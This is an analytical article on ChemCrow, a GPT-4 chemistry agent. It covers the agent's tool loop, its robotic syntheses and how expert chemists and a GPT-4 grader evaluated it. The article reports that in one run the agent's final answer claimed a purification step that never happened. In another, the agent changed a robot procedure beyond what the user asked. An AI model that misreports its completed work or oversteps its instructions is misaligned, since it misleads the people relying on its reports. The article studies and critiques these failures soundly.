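# ChemCrow, the Chemistry Agent Built on GPT-4, and How Experts Graded It

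## How ChemCrow works and what it made in the laboratory

ChemCrow is a computer program for chemists. It connects GPT-4 to 18 outside tools, including chemical databases, reaction predictors and a robotic laboratory. GPT-4 is a language model (a program trained to predict text) that OpenAI released in 2023. The user types a request in plain English. GPT-4 then picks a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. Researchers call a language model that runs in such a loop an agent. ChemCrow's developers came from EPFL in Lausanne, the University of Rochester, IBM Research and the research organisation FutureHouse. They posted a preprint in April 2023 and published the journal article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2024.

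*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) begins with two tasks GPT-4 could not do reliably: multiplying 12,345 by 98,765, and converting an IUPAC name, the systematic name that describes how a molecule's atoms connect, into the molecule's structure. The second failure is serious for a chemist because nearly every further question depends on having the right molecule. Ordinary software could already do this conversion, including OPSIN, a free program from 2011 that uses fixed rules.

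Good chemistry software existed, but few chemists at the bench could use it. Programs for predicting reactions or planning syntheses came as separate packages, each with its own input format and learning curve, and many experimental chemists do not write code. ChemCrow was designed to let GPT-4 operate these packages, choosing which one to use next and relying on them for facts.

ChemCrow works partly because chemists already have a way of writing molecules as text. In SMILES notation, ethanol is CCO, which represents two carbons and an oxygen in a row, with the hydrogens left out. The insect repellent DEET is CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1, where parentheses mark side branches, small letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring, and the repeated 1 marks the two atoms that join to close the ring. Most of ChemCrow's molecule and reaction tools take SMILES as input, so a typical run begins by finding the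 SMILES for whatever the user named. If the user wants to make the molecule, the next step is synthesis planning, which means working backwards from the target to find starting materials that a laboratory can buy and the reactions that turn them into the target.

### The loop

At the start of a run, GPT-4 receives the user's request, a list of tools that describes what each one is for and the form of input it expects, and instructions to write in a fixed four-part format. Under "Thought" it writes where the task stands and what it needs next. Under "Action" it names a tool, and under "Action Input" it writes the tool's input. GPT-4 then pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and pastes the result under "Observation". GPT-4 resumes with a new Thought, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer. GPT-4 only produces text, which the program uses to operate databases and robots.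 ChemCrow takes this design from two earlier systems, ReAct and MRKL, and uses LangChain, a software library for applications of this sort.

The authors' laboratory group published the logs of its runs, so it is possible to follow one call by call. In ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow-runs* the request is to plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent, with no hint as to which one. GPT-4 made five tool calls (the names below are those of the journal article):

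| Tool | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| WebSearch | "common insect repellent molecule" | DEET |
| Name2SMILES | DEET | CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1 |
| ReactionPlanner | the SMILES of DEET | 16 possible routes, with one of them written out as a one-step procedure |
| ExplosiveCheck | DEET and its two starting materials | not known to be explosive |
| ReactionExecute | the SMILES of DEET | a question to the user, then a message that the robot had finished |

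Between tool calls, GPT-4 wrote single sentences, such as one saying that it now needed the SMILES representation of DEET. The choice of molecule came from a web search, and the route came from IBM's planning software. GPT-4 needed no deep chemistry to work out that the name had to be converted to SMILES before the planner could use it, and that the synthesis had to be planned before it was executed.

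In the final answer in that log, GPT-4 reported that the product had been concentrated and purified, but it had not been purified. The robot could not carry out the purification step, and ChemCrow had deleted it before the launch; the step does not appear in the robot's status list. The deletion probably happened inside ReactionExecute, which returned only a message that the procedure was complete, so GPT-4 summarised the plan it had seen earlier.

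GPT-4 can also misread a correct tool result. The supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes a test in which ChemCrow was asked five times to predict what a certain alkyne (a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond) turns into with each of two palladium catalysts, and to explain the difference. The prediction tool gave the correct products in all five runs. In two of them, GPT-4 misread the SMILES of a molecule as a "trans-alkene", which has a double bond outside the ring, when the molecule had none there, and based a wrong explanation on that mistake. The project set out to fix GPT-4's trouble relating text to chemical structures, but the problem remains when GPT-4 has to interpret a structure without a tool.

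In the preprint of *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) asked ChemCrow whether it was cheaper to make the cholesterol drug atorvastatin or to buy it. The price tool returned $9, $63 and $19 for packages of the three reactants and $6 for a package of the drug. GPT-4 added up the reactant prices, got $91, and concluded that buying was cheaper. The comparison is meaningless because the $6 package contained one milligram of the drug, while the reactants came in far larger amounts. Bran, Cox and colleagues present this as a limitation and suggest adding more tools, though a tool for comparing equal quantities helps only if GPT-4 uses it when needed.

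### The tools

ChemCrow's tools fall into four groups. The journal article gives the total as 18, but its methods section describes 19, and one of the robot logs also shows 19 loaded.

The general tools are not specific to chemistry. WebSearch returns snippets from the first page of Google results. LitSearch searches scientific papers by converting passages into lists of numbers, which are similar for passages on similar subjects. It then finds the passages closest to the question, summarises each one and passes the summaries to GPT-4 with references. A Python tool lets GPT-4 write and run code. The Human tool sends the user a question when the next step is unclear.

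Among the molecule tools, Name2SMILES converts a molecule's name to SMILES, which GPT-4 could not do reliably. It searches the catalogue of the chemical supplier Chemspace first, then the public database PubChem, and uses OPSIN if both fail. Other tools in the group return a molecule's price, weight or patent status. ModifyMol produces a close variant of a molecule by applying one of 50 reliable reactions from medicinal chemistry, which is useful for finding alternatives to a drug candidate.

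The Similarity tool measures how different the variant is. It breaks each molecule into a list of small structural features (roughly, each atom together with its near neighbours) and computes a score called the Tanimoto similarity: the number of features that the two molecules share, divided by the number of distinct features that occur in either. Suppose one molecule has 30 features and the other has 25, and 15 of these are common to both. Adding 30 and 25 counts the shared features twice, so they have to come off once:

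15 / (30 + 25 − 15) = 15 / 40 = 0.375

Two identical lists score 1, and two lists with nothing in common score 0.

Most of the chemical knowledge is in the reaction tools. ReactionPredict and ReactionPlanner both use models from IBM Research that treat a reaction as translation, with the starting materials as a sentence in one language and the product as the sentence in another. ReactionPredict works forwards from the starting materials to the product. In one logged task, the user asked for the boiling point of the product of isoamyl acetate and ethanol. GPT-4 gave the tool the two SMILES joined by a full stop, got back the SMILES of isoamyl alcohol, looked up that compound's registry number, and found a boiling point of 130 °C on the web. The reaction also forms ethyl acetate, but the tool left it out and GPT-4 did not correct the omission. ReactionPlanner works backwards from the target,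 over several steps if necessary, and writes a procedure with quantities and conditions. The fourth group is three safety tools that check for chemical weapons, explosives and general hazards.

### Four syntheses on a robot

ChemCrow can run chemical reactions as well as answer questions about them. Its ReactionExecute tool sends procedures over the internet to RoboRXN, IBM Research's robotic synthesis laboratory.

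The robot often rejects the procedures that the planning software predicts, because the software works from patterns in earlier procedures and nothing guarantees that a particular machine can perform the steps. Bran and colleagues give "not enough solvent" and "invalid purify action" as typical errors. Normally a person would read the error and edit the procedure, but ReactionExecute does this automatically. It fetches the error from the platform, has a language model propose a correction, submits the corrected version, and repeats this until the platform reports no more errors. In the DEET run, the only correction needed was removing the purification step. The robot can run a corrected procedure, but the chemistry may still be bad.

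The authors write that this loop removes the need for human intervention, but their log of another run, for the compound Takemoto's catalyst, shows ChemCrow needing help. The robot did not recognise one of the ingredients, so ChemCrow stopped and asked the user what to do. The user typed a general rule for renaming and measuring any ingredient the robot could not find. ChemCrow applied the rule to that ingredient and then, without asking, to a second one. It then raised the amount of solvent on its own. ChemCrow usefully generalised from one instruction, but a person who knew the robot's conventions had to supply it.

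A person also had to approve the launch. In both runs, the program reported that the reaction was ready, asked for a yes or no, and waited until the user typed yes. ReactionExecute always includes this step. Users could also tell the agent to ask before other tasks, such as the next stage of a data analysis. In the paper's description of the syntheses, "autonomous" refers to the work before and after this approval.

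RoboRXN made four known compounds this way: DEET and three thiourea catalysts named after the chemists Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto. The catalysts are small organic molecules that speed up reactions without a metal. For one of them, the user asked ChemCrow to find a thiourea catalyst for the Diels–Alder reaction (a standard way of building rings) and then make it. For the Takemoto catalyst, the user supplied the full IUPAC name.

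Mass spectrometry, which measures the mass of the molecules in a sample, confirmed the products. For DEET, the supplement gives an expected value of 192 and a measured value of 192.14. The three catalysts matched about as closely, at 501.02 against an expected 501, 413.14 against 413, and 421.08 against 421. Because the starting materials were known and the reactions well understood, these matches are decent evidence that the intended molecules formed, but they don't show how much formed. The supplement reports no yields for any of the four products, and the three catalysts were analysed straight from the reaction mixture, so there was no isolated catalyst to weigh. The supplement and the public log also give different reaction times for DEET, so the analysed sample may come from a different run.

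The chemistry was also easy. Each of the four syntheses was a single reaction between two components. The authors acknowledge that someone with access to the same tools could have used them one at a time "with likely the same result". The syntheses show that GPT-4 could pass the right information between the tools, from an English sentence to a running robot. They are weak evidence that GPT-4 has chemical skill, and the authors do not present them as evidence of it.

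### The chromophore

The remaining laboratory result is a new chromophore, a molecule or part of a molecule that absorbs light. The authors wanted its absorption to peak at 369 nanometres, in the near ultraviolet. They gave ChemCrow a dataset of 20,247 chromophore and solvent combinations with their measured properties, and told it to train a model and use the model to choose from a list of candidates.

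ChemCrow used its Python tool to load and clean the data and to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On test data, the forest's root mean squared error, a measure of how far off a typical prediction is, was 37 nm. The candidates came from applying the 50 medicinal-chemistry reactions to ingredients in stock at the robotic facility. Filters removed molecules that appeared in patents or in PubChem and those without a predicted route from the available stock. ChemCrow proposed one of the 35 that remained. Chemists appear to have made it by hand, since the supplement describes ordinary glassware. They checked its structure with nuclear magnetic resonance as well as mass spectrometry, a more thorough check than the robot's products received. The molecule's absorption peaked at 336 nm.

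The new molecule peaked at 336 nm, missing the 369 nm target by 33 nm. The model's typical error on its test data was 37 nm, so it did about as well on the new molecule. If its errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the molecules predicted to peak at 369 nm will peak between 332 and 406 nm. The new molecule falls just inside that range, but the range is so wide that this is not impressive. The supplement lists the three training molecules most similar to the new one, with Tanimoto scores of 0.385, 0.380 and 0.373. They peak at 347, 351 and 415 nm. Averaging those three peaks would have given a prediction of 371 nm, which is off by 35 nm.

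The low similarity scores count in the model's favour, because they mean that its training data contained nothing very close to this molecule. Still, the researchers made only one of the 35 candidates, and without measurements on a few of the others, we can't tell whether the model's choice was better than a random pick from the list. The case shows that ChemCrow could take a data analysis from a raw file to a suggestion that chemists could make and measure, which was new enough to report in 2023.

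### Versions and successors

ChemCrow had 13 tools in the preprint of April 2023, 17 in a later version and 18 in the journal article of May 2024. In the 17-tool version, Bran and colleagues reported only that ChemCrow had planned the four syntheses. In the journal article, they also reported that the robot had carried them out. Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes described a similar agent at the same time as the first preprint. Bran and colleagues present the two as parallel work, and say that the other agent concentrated on cloud laboratories, which scientists operate remotely, while ChemCrow covered a wider range of chemical tasks and tools.

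The full system never became public, and the open-source version contains 12 of the tools. The page for version 0.3.4 of the package, PyPI's *ChemCrow*, warns users not to expect to reproduce the article's results with it. The page attributes the missing tools to restrictions on the use of outside services and to concern about dual use, meaning that the same tool could be used for harm. Another version of the PyPI page mentions only the restrictions. Development of the public code seems to have stopped, as the tracking site What's Trending in AI, in its entry *chemcrow-public*, dates the last change to 19 December 2024.

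In 2025, FutureHouse released a chemistry agent called Phoenix, which appears to be a direct descendant of ChemCrow. Its status in 2026 is less certain.

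## The expert chemists' comparison with GPT-4

To find out whether the tools made GPT-4 better at chemistry, Bran and colleagues gave the same tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 on its own, and people graded both sets of answers. They instructed plain GPT-4 to act as an expert chemist and gave it no tools or web access. Few tests of language models in chemistry existed at the time and none was standard, so they wrote their own tasks with the help of expert chemists. There were two rounds of grading, with different graders, and later writers have confused the two.

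### The authors as graders

In the preprint of April 2023, Bran and colleagues graded the answers to 12 tasks themselves, out of ten:

| | ChemCrow | Plain GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the chemistry | 9.25 | 4.79 | 4.46 |
| Completion of the task | 9.62 | 6.87 | 2.75 |

GPT-4 did better on completion than on correctness, so it often gave a full answer with bad chemistry in it. On one synthesis task, its general plan contained useful ideas, but the route was wrong and GPT-4 seemed to lose track of how far the synthesis had got. It did better with well-known drugs such as paracetamol, whose synthesis it described correctly, though the authors suspected that it was repeating a route from its training data.

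The graders had built one of the two systems, which is an obvious source of bias. Bran and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that an impartial team of chemists should repeat the test as an A/B experiment, in which graders compare two answers without knowing which system produced each. They also conceded that their choice of tasks and their way of combining scores could introduce bias. The gap of almost four and a half points is probably too big to be due to favouritism alone, but nobody can say how much favouritism contributed.

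These first-round scores were still being cited in December 2024, seven months after the journal article appeared with a proper panel. In *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, Ramos, Collison and White (2024) gave ChemCrow's accuracy "under human evaluation" as 9.24 against 4.79, but did not mention that the evaluators were ChemCrow's developers. Andrew White is an author of both papers, so this was probably an old number that nobody updated. Where the figures 9.24 or 9.25 appear elsewhere, they are also the developers' grades for their own system.

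### Four chemists and 14 tasks

For later versions of the preprint and for the journal article, four expert chemists graded the answers, and the number of tasks rose to 14. The tasks covered synthesis, molecular design and chemical logic. One was to propose a route to safinamide, a drug for Parkinson's disease. Others were to propose a new metal-free organic catalyst or to predict whether a reaction would work. The chemists graded each answer on the correctness of its chemistry, the quality of its reasoning and how far it completed the task. They also picked the answer they found more satisfying.

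The chemists worked from a prepared sheet that held ChemCrow's and GPT-4's answers to every task. Wherever an answer named a molecule, the sheet showed a drawing of it, which is much easier to check than a systematic name. According to Bran and colleagues, GPT-4's answers made the sheet hard to prepare. The names in them often did not match the reactions described, and some passages had several possible readings, so somebody had to choose an interpretation before the panel saw the answers. A more generous interpretation would have made GPT-4 look better, so the panel's grades reflected that person's choices as well as GPT-4's chemistry.

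Two measures were meant to hide which system wrote each answer. The sheet showed the two answers in random order, and an extra step rewrote ChemCrow's answer as a summary. Without that step, the labels "Thought" and "Action" would have identified the answer as ChemCrow's.

The blinding was probably weak. In the logs that ur-whitelab published, ChemCrow's final answer is sometimes followed by a second version in flowing prose, apparently from the summary step. The one for a request about nitroglycerin includes the words "By using the Name2SMILES action", and a chemist who read that would know the answer came from the system with tools. The content could also reveal which system wrote an answer, because ChemCrow's synthesis plans came from IBM's software with quantities, temperatures and stirring times, while GPT-4's contained names that did not parse. This blinding is still much better than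 none, and it removes the worst fault of the first round, but it doesn't make the panel's overall preference independent of the chemists' opinions of tools.

### What the panel found

The chemists rated ChemCrow higher than GPT-4 on correctness and completion, with the largest lead on the harder tasks, and strongly preferred its answers overall. The journal article gives the scores only in its charts. A separate copy of GPT-4 that graded the same answers rated plain GPT-4 higher.

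ChemCrow and GPT-4 scored about the same on quality of reasoning. Bran and colleagues expected this, because ChemCrow relies on GPT-4 for its reasoning. Yet their conclusion contradicts this result, stating that ChemCrow outperforms GPT-4 on "chemical factuality, reasoning and completeness". In an earlier version of the preprint, they wrote that the human graders scored ChemCrow higher on all three criteria. They seem to have corrected the results section for the journal but missed the conclusion. The results section is more reliable, since it treats reasoning separately and gives a cause for the tie.

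The similar grades for reasoning also fit the way the system works. If tools supply the facts and GPT-4 supplies the reasoning, adding tools should raise the grade for facts and leave the grade for reasoning roughly unchanged. Bran and colleagues similarly write that outside tools "cannot fully rectify" faulty reasoning by the language model.

Plain GPT-4 beat ChemCrow on easy tasks about well-known molecules. The journal article's examples are DEET and paracetamol in one place, and paracetamol and aspirin in another. GPT-4's training data presumably included many descriptions of how to make these molecules, so it could write a fuller answer from memory. The DEET result is a little awkward for ChemCrow because the article opens with that molecule and the robot went on to make it, though a robot can successfully make a compound from a plan that a chemist finds poor.

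The log of the robot run gives an idea of what a chemist might mark down, although the panel may have seen a different answer. The plan promises 500 milligrams of DEET and starts from 0.5 millimoles of 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, the ingredient that sets the limit. One millimole of DEET weighs about 191 milligrams, and each molecule of the chloride can give at most one molecule of DEET:

0.5 mmol × 191 mg/mmol ≈ 96 mg

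So the plan's maximum yield was less than a fifth of the stated amount. The error came from either the planning software or the step that translated its output into English, and GPT-4 passed it on without checking it.

In defence of ChemCrow's losses, Bran and colleagues say that in all the experiments they told it to favour its tools over what GPT-4 already knew, to show what the tools could do. Without that instruction, they say, it might have answered the aspirin question from memory and done as well as GPT-4. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

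### How much 14 tasks can show

The article reports that each average is based on 56 human ratings, which is 14 tasks times four chemists. These ratings are not independent. For example, if GPT-4 proposes a route that doesn't lead to the target, all four chemists are likely to give it a low mark, so the fourth mark adds little evidence to the first three.

There is a standard correction for this. Let *m* be the number of graders per task and *ρ* the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between tasks. The ratings are then worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

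effective ratings = total ratings / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With four graders and *ρ* = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the effective number of ratings is 56 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 22. The uncertainty around an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so a confidence interval that treats all 56 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.6. Adding more tasks would have helped far more than adding more chemists. With a hundred graders and the same *ρ*, the effective number would rise only to about 28.

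The figure of 56 ratings also conflicts with the supplement to the journal article. There, Bran and colleagues state that task 11, which concerns nitroglycerin, received no scores because ChemCrow stopped when it found that the compound was explosive. That leaves 13 graded tasks and 52 ratings. In the earlier preprint, task 11 was a search for a molecule with a similar mode of action to a known one, and its caption refers to scores. In the public logs of ur-whitelab, the folder of 14 tasks contains a run that matches this older task, while the nitroglycerin run is filed separately among material for the paper's figures. Most likely, Bran and colleagues replaced the task after the grading and kept the old total. The difference is small, since 52 ratings would be equivalent to about 21 independent ones on the same assumption, but the 14 tasks in the supplement probably differ slightly from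 the 14 that the panel graded.

Counting wins is a cruder way to compare the systems. GPT-4 seems to have won at least three of the 14 tasks (DEET, aspirin and a comparison of two palladium catalysts), which would leave ChemCrow with 11 at most. If the systems were equally good and each task were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. This count ignores the size of each win, and some of ChemCrow's were clear. For one of the robot's catalysts, GPT-4 gave a route that did not lead to the target. The panel's verdict that ChemCrow did better on these tasks is believable, but 14 tasks are too few to estimate precisely how much better it did, or to make a confident claim about any one of the three groups of tasks.

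### One task, five times

Each system's grade on a task also depended on which answer it happened to produce. Bran and colleagues examined this by running the task on the two palladium catalysts five times. They chose this task because it needs several tools and some interpretation at the end. The predicted products were right in every run, but GPT-4's explanation was wrong in two.

Two of the five runs failed even though GPT-4 ran at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and at 0.1 a model nearly always picks the most likely one, so the five answers might have been expected to be almost identical. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, which could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, but they show that a single run is a poor guide. On this task the experts gave both systems nine or more out of ten, with plain GPT-4 slightly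 ahead. ChemCrow's grade would presumably have been lower if they had graded one of the two failed runs.

The five answers share another error, which the authors don't mention. In Bran and colleagues' summary of the runs, GPT-4 called the product of the first reaction a "cis-alkene" all five times. "Cis" and "trans" describe which sides of a double bond the attached groups are on. The starting molecule's triple bond is at the end of a chain, so the product's double bond is too, and a double bond there has no cis or trans form. GPT-4 was probably repeating the textbook rule that this catalyst gives cis-alkenes, without checking whether the rule applied.

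Bran and colleagues acknowledge that individual results are hard to reproduce, and blame this partly on using a closed model over the internet, which gives researchers little control. They suggest using open models instead, though these may reason less well. Running every task several times and grading all the answers would also have worked, but the four chemists would have had much more to grade.

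### What the comparison leaves out

ChemCrow had its tools and a loop that made GPT-4 write down its next step, and plain GPT-4 had neither. The panel's result therefore applies to the whole package and cannot show which parts helped. Researchers usually find this out by removing one component at a time and repeating the test. Even one extra comparison, with GPT-4 given only web search, would have been useful, because a search engine can find published procedures for many of the molecules in the tasks.

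Some tasks were impossible without outside access. One asked for a molecule similar to paracetamol, its price, and a synthesis if the molecule cost more than $200 or was not for sale. Another asked what the ingredients for atorvastatin would cost. GPT-4 has no access to suppliers' current prices, so it must either decline to answer or guess. A low completion grade on such a task is fair, but it results from the missing prices rather than from any fault in GPT-4's chemistry.

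Bran and colleagues write that they designed the tasks to test how well language models use "chemistry-specific tools" and solve problems in the field. That is a sensible aim for developing an agent, but it favors ChemCrow in a comparison with GPT-4, which had no tools. They list "implicit bias in task selection" among the weaknesses of their evaluation and call for a larger and more varied set of tasks.

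About half of the tasks ask for a synthesis, and ChemCrow takes those routes from IBM's planner, so the synthesis grades largely reflect the planner's quality. Bran and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to expect ChemCrow to outperform the planning tools it uses. A working chemist would therefore be more interested in a comparison with a chemist who uses the same planner directly than in the comparison with GPT-4. If using the tools one by one would have given the same results on these tasks, as it probably would for the robot syntheses, ChemCrow's advantage for an expert is saved time, which the panel did not measure. The advantage is larger for someone who can't operate the planner.

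### Stronger models

The experts compared ChemCrow with the GPT-4 of 2023, and models without tools have become much better at chemistry since. In 2025, *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* introduced ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions with known answers. On average, the best language models scored higher than the best human chemists in the study, but the models failed some basic tasks and were overconfident in their answers.

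ChemBench avoids several weaknesses of the ChemCrow study. It has about 200 times as many items, and their answers are known in advance, so grading is automatic and doesn't require anyone to judge which of two responses is more satisfying. But it measures something narrower, because a question with a fixed answer doesn't test whether a model can plan a synthesis that a laboratory could carry out. A high score on ChemBench is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model would do on the tasks that the four chemists graded.

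Its results still weaken one reason for giving a model tools. In 2023 GPT-4 lacked chemical knowledge that ChemCrow's databases and predictors could supply, and that gap has since narrowed. But the failures on basic tasks are a reason to keep the tools, because a lightweight program that is always right about a simple matter is still useful to a model that is usually right but doesn't detect its own errors. ChemCrow also has tools that a model needs however much chemistry it has learned, such as a connection to a supplier to get today's price and a connection to a robot to run a reaction.

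## Why GPT-4 failed as a grader

Grading by expert chemists is slow and expensive, so Bran and colleagues also had a separate instance of GPT-4 grade the answers from ChemCrow and plain GPT-4. This grader, which they called EvaluatorGPT, rated plain GPT-4 higher, while the human panel strongly preferred ChemCrow.

### The grading prompt

Bran and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as a chemistry teacher marking two students. It had to grade each one from 1 to 10 on whether the thought process was right and whether the answer addressed the full problem, then list each answer's strengths and weaknesses and suggest improvements. This grader, called EvaluatorGPT, had no tools and no answer key. Bran and colleagues also did not ask it to grade the correctness of the chemistry, one of the human panel's three criteria. In their April 2023 preprint, they conceded that it could not assess accuracy.

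In that preprint, EvaluatorGPT rated the two systems as roughly equivalent, although the developers' grades put GPT-4 far behind on correctness. From June 2023 on, the paper reported that EvaluatorGPT gave plain GPT-4 higher grades on average. The abstract of the 17-tool version still included the earlier finding that GPT-4 as a grader "cannot distinguish between clearly wrong GPT-4 completions and Chemcrow's performance". EvaluatorGPT gave each answer a single grade, so the two tasks added since April could have turned a tie into a small lead. It is fairly certain that EvaluatorGPT's grades disagreed with the chemists' grades, but less certain that they really favoured GPT-4.

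### The Takemoto catalyst

The clearest failure was on Takemoto's catalyst, one of the molecules that the robot made. Its two halves, an aromatic ring and a six-carbon ring that carries a nitrogen group, are joined by a link that contains sulphur. ChemCrow's route joined ready-made halves in a single reaction, and the experts rated the route highly.

GPT-4 proposed six stages. It started from a six-carbon ring with an alcohol group and a nitrogen group, and added a protecting group to the alcohol to temporarily keep it from reacting. It turned the nitrogen group into a reactive group containing sulphur, and prepared the other half of the molecule separately with its own protecting group. It then joined the halves and removed both protecting groups.

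This route does not produce the catalyst. Removing the protecting groups exposes the alcohol again, so the product would contain oxygen, but Takemoto's catalyst has none. The second stage also uses up the nitrogen group that the catalyst needs on that ring. In the supplement, Bran and colleagues add that the protecting groups were unnecessary and that the route risked losing the molecule's handedness (its left- or right-handed arrangement in space).

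EvaluatorGPT nevertheless gave GPT-4 the higher grade. It wrote that the answer "addresses stereochemistry and protecting group strategies" and showed "a deep understanding of organic synthesis". Stereochemistry deals with handedness, so EvaluatorGPT praised GPT-4 for two things the experts had listed as faults. GPT-4's answer did discuss both topics, as a good answer about a difficult synthesis usually would. ChemCrow's answer had no reason to, since a one-step route needs no protecting groups.

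### Grades on other tasks

EvaluatorGPT did not always score plain GPT-4 higher than ChemCrow. In the April 2023 preprint, it gave ChemCrow 9 and GPT-4 6 on the task about making atorvastatin and the cost of its ingredients. ChemCrow deserved the higher score if the aim was to reward real prices, but the answer that received the 9 was apparently the one with ChemCrow's meaningless price comparison.

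On another task in that preprint, one answer declined the request on legal grounds. EvaluatorGPT gave it 5 and the other answer 9. It could have given these grades even if it knew the chemistry, because its prompt told it to judge whether an answer addressed the full problem, and a refusal doesn't. A teacher who cared about the law might have reversed the grades, but neither of the prompt's two criteria covered legality.

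EvaluatorGPT and the chemists gave similar scores to the answers comparing two palladium catalysts. EvaluatorGPT gave ChemCrow 9 and GPT-4 10, and the chemists' averages were 9.5 and 9.9. The textbook explanation of these catalysts is well known, so a fluent answer was also likely to be good.

### Missing knowledge, or a bad test?

Bran and colleagues argue that when GPT-4 lacks the understanding to answer a question, it also lacks the information to judge other answers to it, so it grades them by how fluent and complete they look. They conclude that such a grader is unusable where facts matter and that for scientific tasks it "for now, cannot replace expert human assessment".

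The argument fits the paper's finding that GPT-4 had trouble turning systematic names into structures. GPT-4's answers were full of such names. For one stage of the Takemoto route, the text describes an open-chain silicon protecting group on the alcohol, but the name describes a ring containing silicon. A grader that can't convert the name into a structure will miss the mismatch. The chemists worked from drawings made with OPSIN, a tool that EvaluatorGPT lacked, so their better grading was not due to their knowledge alone.

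Someone who can't solve a problem may still be able to check a solution. Most people can check a finished sudoku faster than they can fill one in. The fatal error in the Takemoto route could be found by checking. The name of GPT-4's starting material ends in "-ol", which marks an alcohol, and the last stage explicitly uncovers that alcohol, but the target's name doesn't indicate one. GPT-4 could almost certainly interpret "-ol", so it had enough knowledge to find this error, but it apparently did not check for it.

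The order of the output may have contributed to the failure. The prompt lists the grade before the strengths and weaknesses. If EvaluatorGPT wrote them in that order, the grade could not depend on the analysis that followed, because a language model writes from left to right.

The lack of a correctness criterion in EvaluatorGPT's prompt can't explain all of its disagreement with the chemists. Without correctness, ChemCrow still comes out slightly ahead in the chemists' grades, because it tied with GPT-4 on reasoning and led on completion. EvaluatorGPT used roughly those two criteria and put GPT-4 ahead. Its Takemoto grade was also wrong by the prompt's own standard, since a route to a different molecule doesn't address the problem.

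The data cannot separate the other possible causes. EvaluatorGPT might have done better with an instruction to check each step, a reference answer, or ChemCrow's own tools, but the paper reports no run with any of these. The tools were an especially natural option to try because Name2SMILES could have flagged the names in GPT-4's answer that did not correspond to any structure. The order of the answers may also have mattered. The supplement describes shuffling them for the human panel but mentions no such step for EvaluatorGPT. If one system was always the first student, a bias toward one position would look like a preference for that system.

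### Answer keys

Later research shows that an answer key makes a large difference. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models that compared an answer with a reference were far better graders than a model that had to decide for itself whether the answer was right. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested a grader that had the correct answer in its prompt. A person also labeled 50 answers from each model for each of three types of factual question, and the grader agreed with that person on 98.0%, 99.3% and 100% of the answers for the three types.

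An answer key helps only if the grader follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and found that models often graded by their own beliefs instead. This might help when the key is false, but it would lead to wrong grades when the key is right and the model is wrong, which is when a chemist would want the key.

Some of ChemCrow's tasks have an obvious answer to grade against, such as the boiling point of a reaction's product. Synthesis planning is harder to grade because a molecule can have many good routes besides the reference. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* describes a similar case in mathematics, where a problem asks for a graph with certain properties. Checking the properties can be easier than working out whether two graphs are the same. For the Takemoto task, a program that follows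 each reaction forward and compares the final product with the target would probably be more useful than a reference answer.

### Models that favour their own answers

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 favoured its own writing, a tendency called self-preference. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) traces research on self-preference back to 2023 and reports that models better at recognising their own output also favour it more. This explanation is weaker here because GPT-4 also wrote ChemCrow's answers. But those answers included material from other programs, such as IBM's procedures, so plain GPT-4's answers may still have been closer to the grader's own writing.

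Much of what researchers measured as self-preference also has other explanations. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with verifiable answers and found that strong models favour their own answers more than weak ones do, but that much of this preference is correct because their answers are better. Having the grader reason at length before its verdict reduced the harmful part of the preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies with a control group, in which the grader judged comparable answers that it had not written. On average, the grader's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the experiments that had reported a bias no longer showed a statistically significant one.

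This result favours Bran and colleagues' explanation over the idea that GPT-4 has a bias towards its own answers. A model is likely to be unsure about the same questions that it answers badly, and an unsure grader can judge little except how an answer looks. However, EvaluatorGPT's grades can't show which explanation is right, because no other company's model graded the same answers.

### Model graders in chemistry

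Studies that compare model graders with experts in chemistry and nearby fields have given mixed results. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had versions of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, grade procedures for making materials. The August version's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the consensus of three highly confident experts and 0.61 with that of all eight experts (1 is perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, 0 is none). The November version's scores agreed less with the three, at 0.63, but more with all eight, at 0.75.

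*LeMat-Synth* (2025) reports much weaker agreement. Its graders scored synthesis procedures that language models had extracted from scientific papers. The best grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the human experts, and scored 0.28 out of 1 on a stricter measure that also penalises a grader for being too generous or too harsh overall.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. *LeMat-Synth* had 19 or 20 papers per grader, and the significance levels in the GPT-4o study imply about 20 procedures. With 20 items, a measured correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8, and one of 0.41 with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. Both studies suggest that model grades carry some information, but neither is large enough to show whether a model could replace a chemist as a grader.

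The problem also appears in law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models took a Polish qualifying exam for a legal appeals body, and another model's grades differed substantially from the examining committee's.

### Judging synthesis routes

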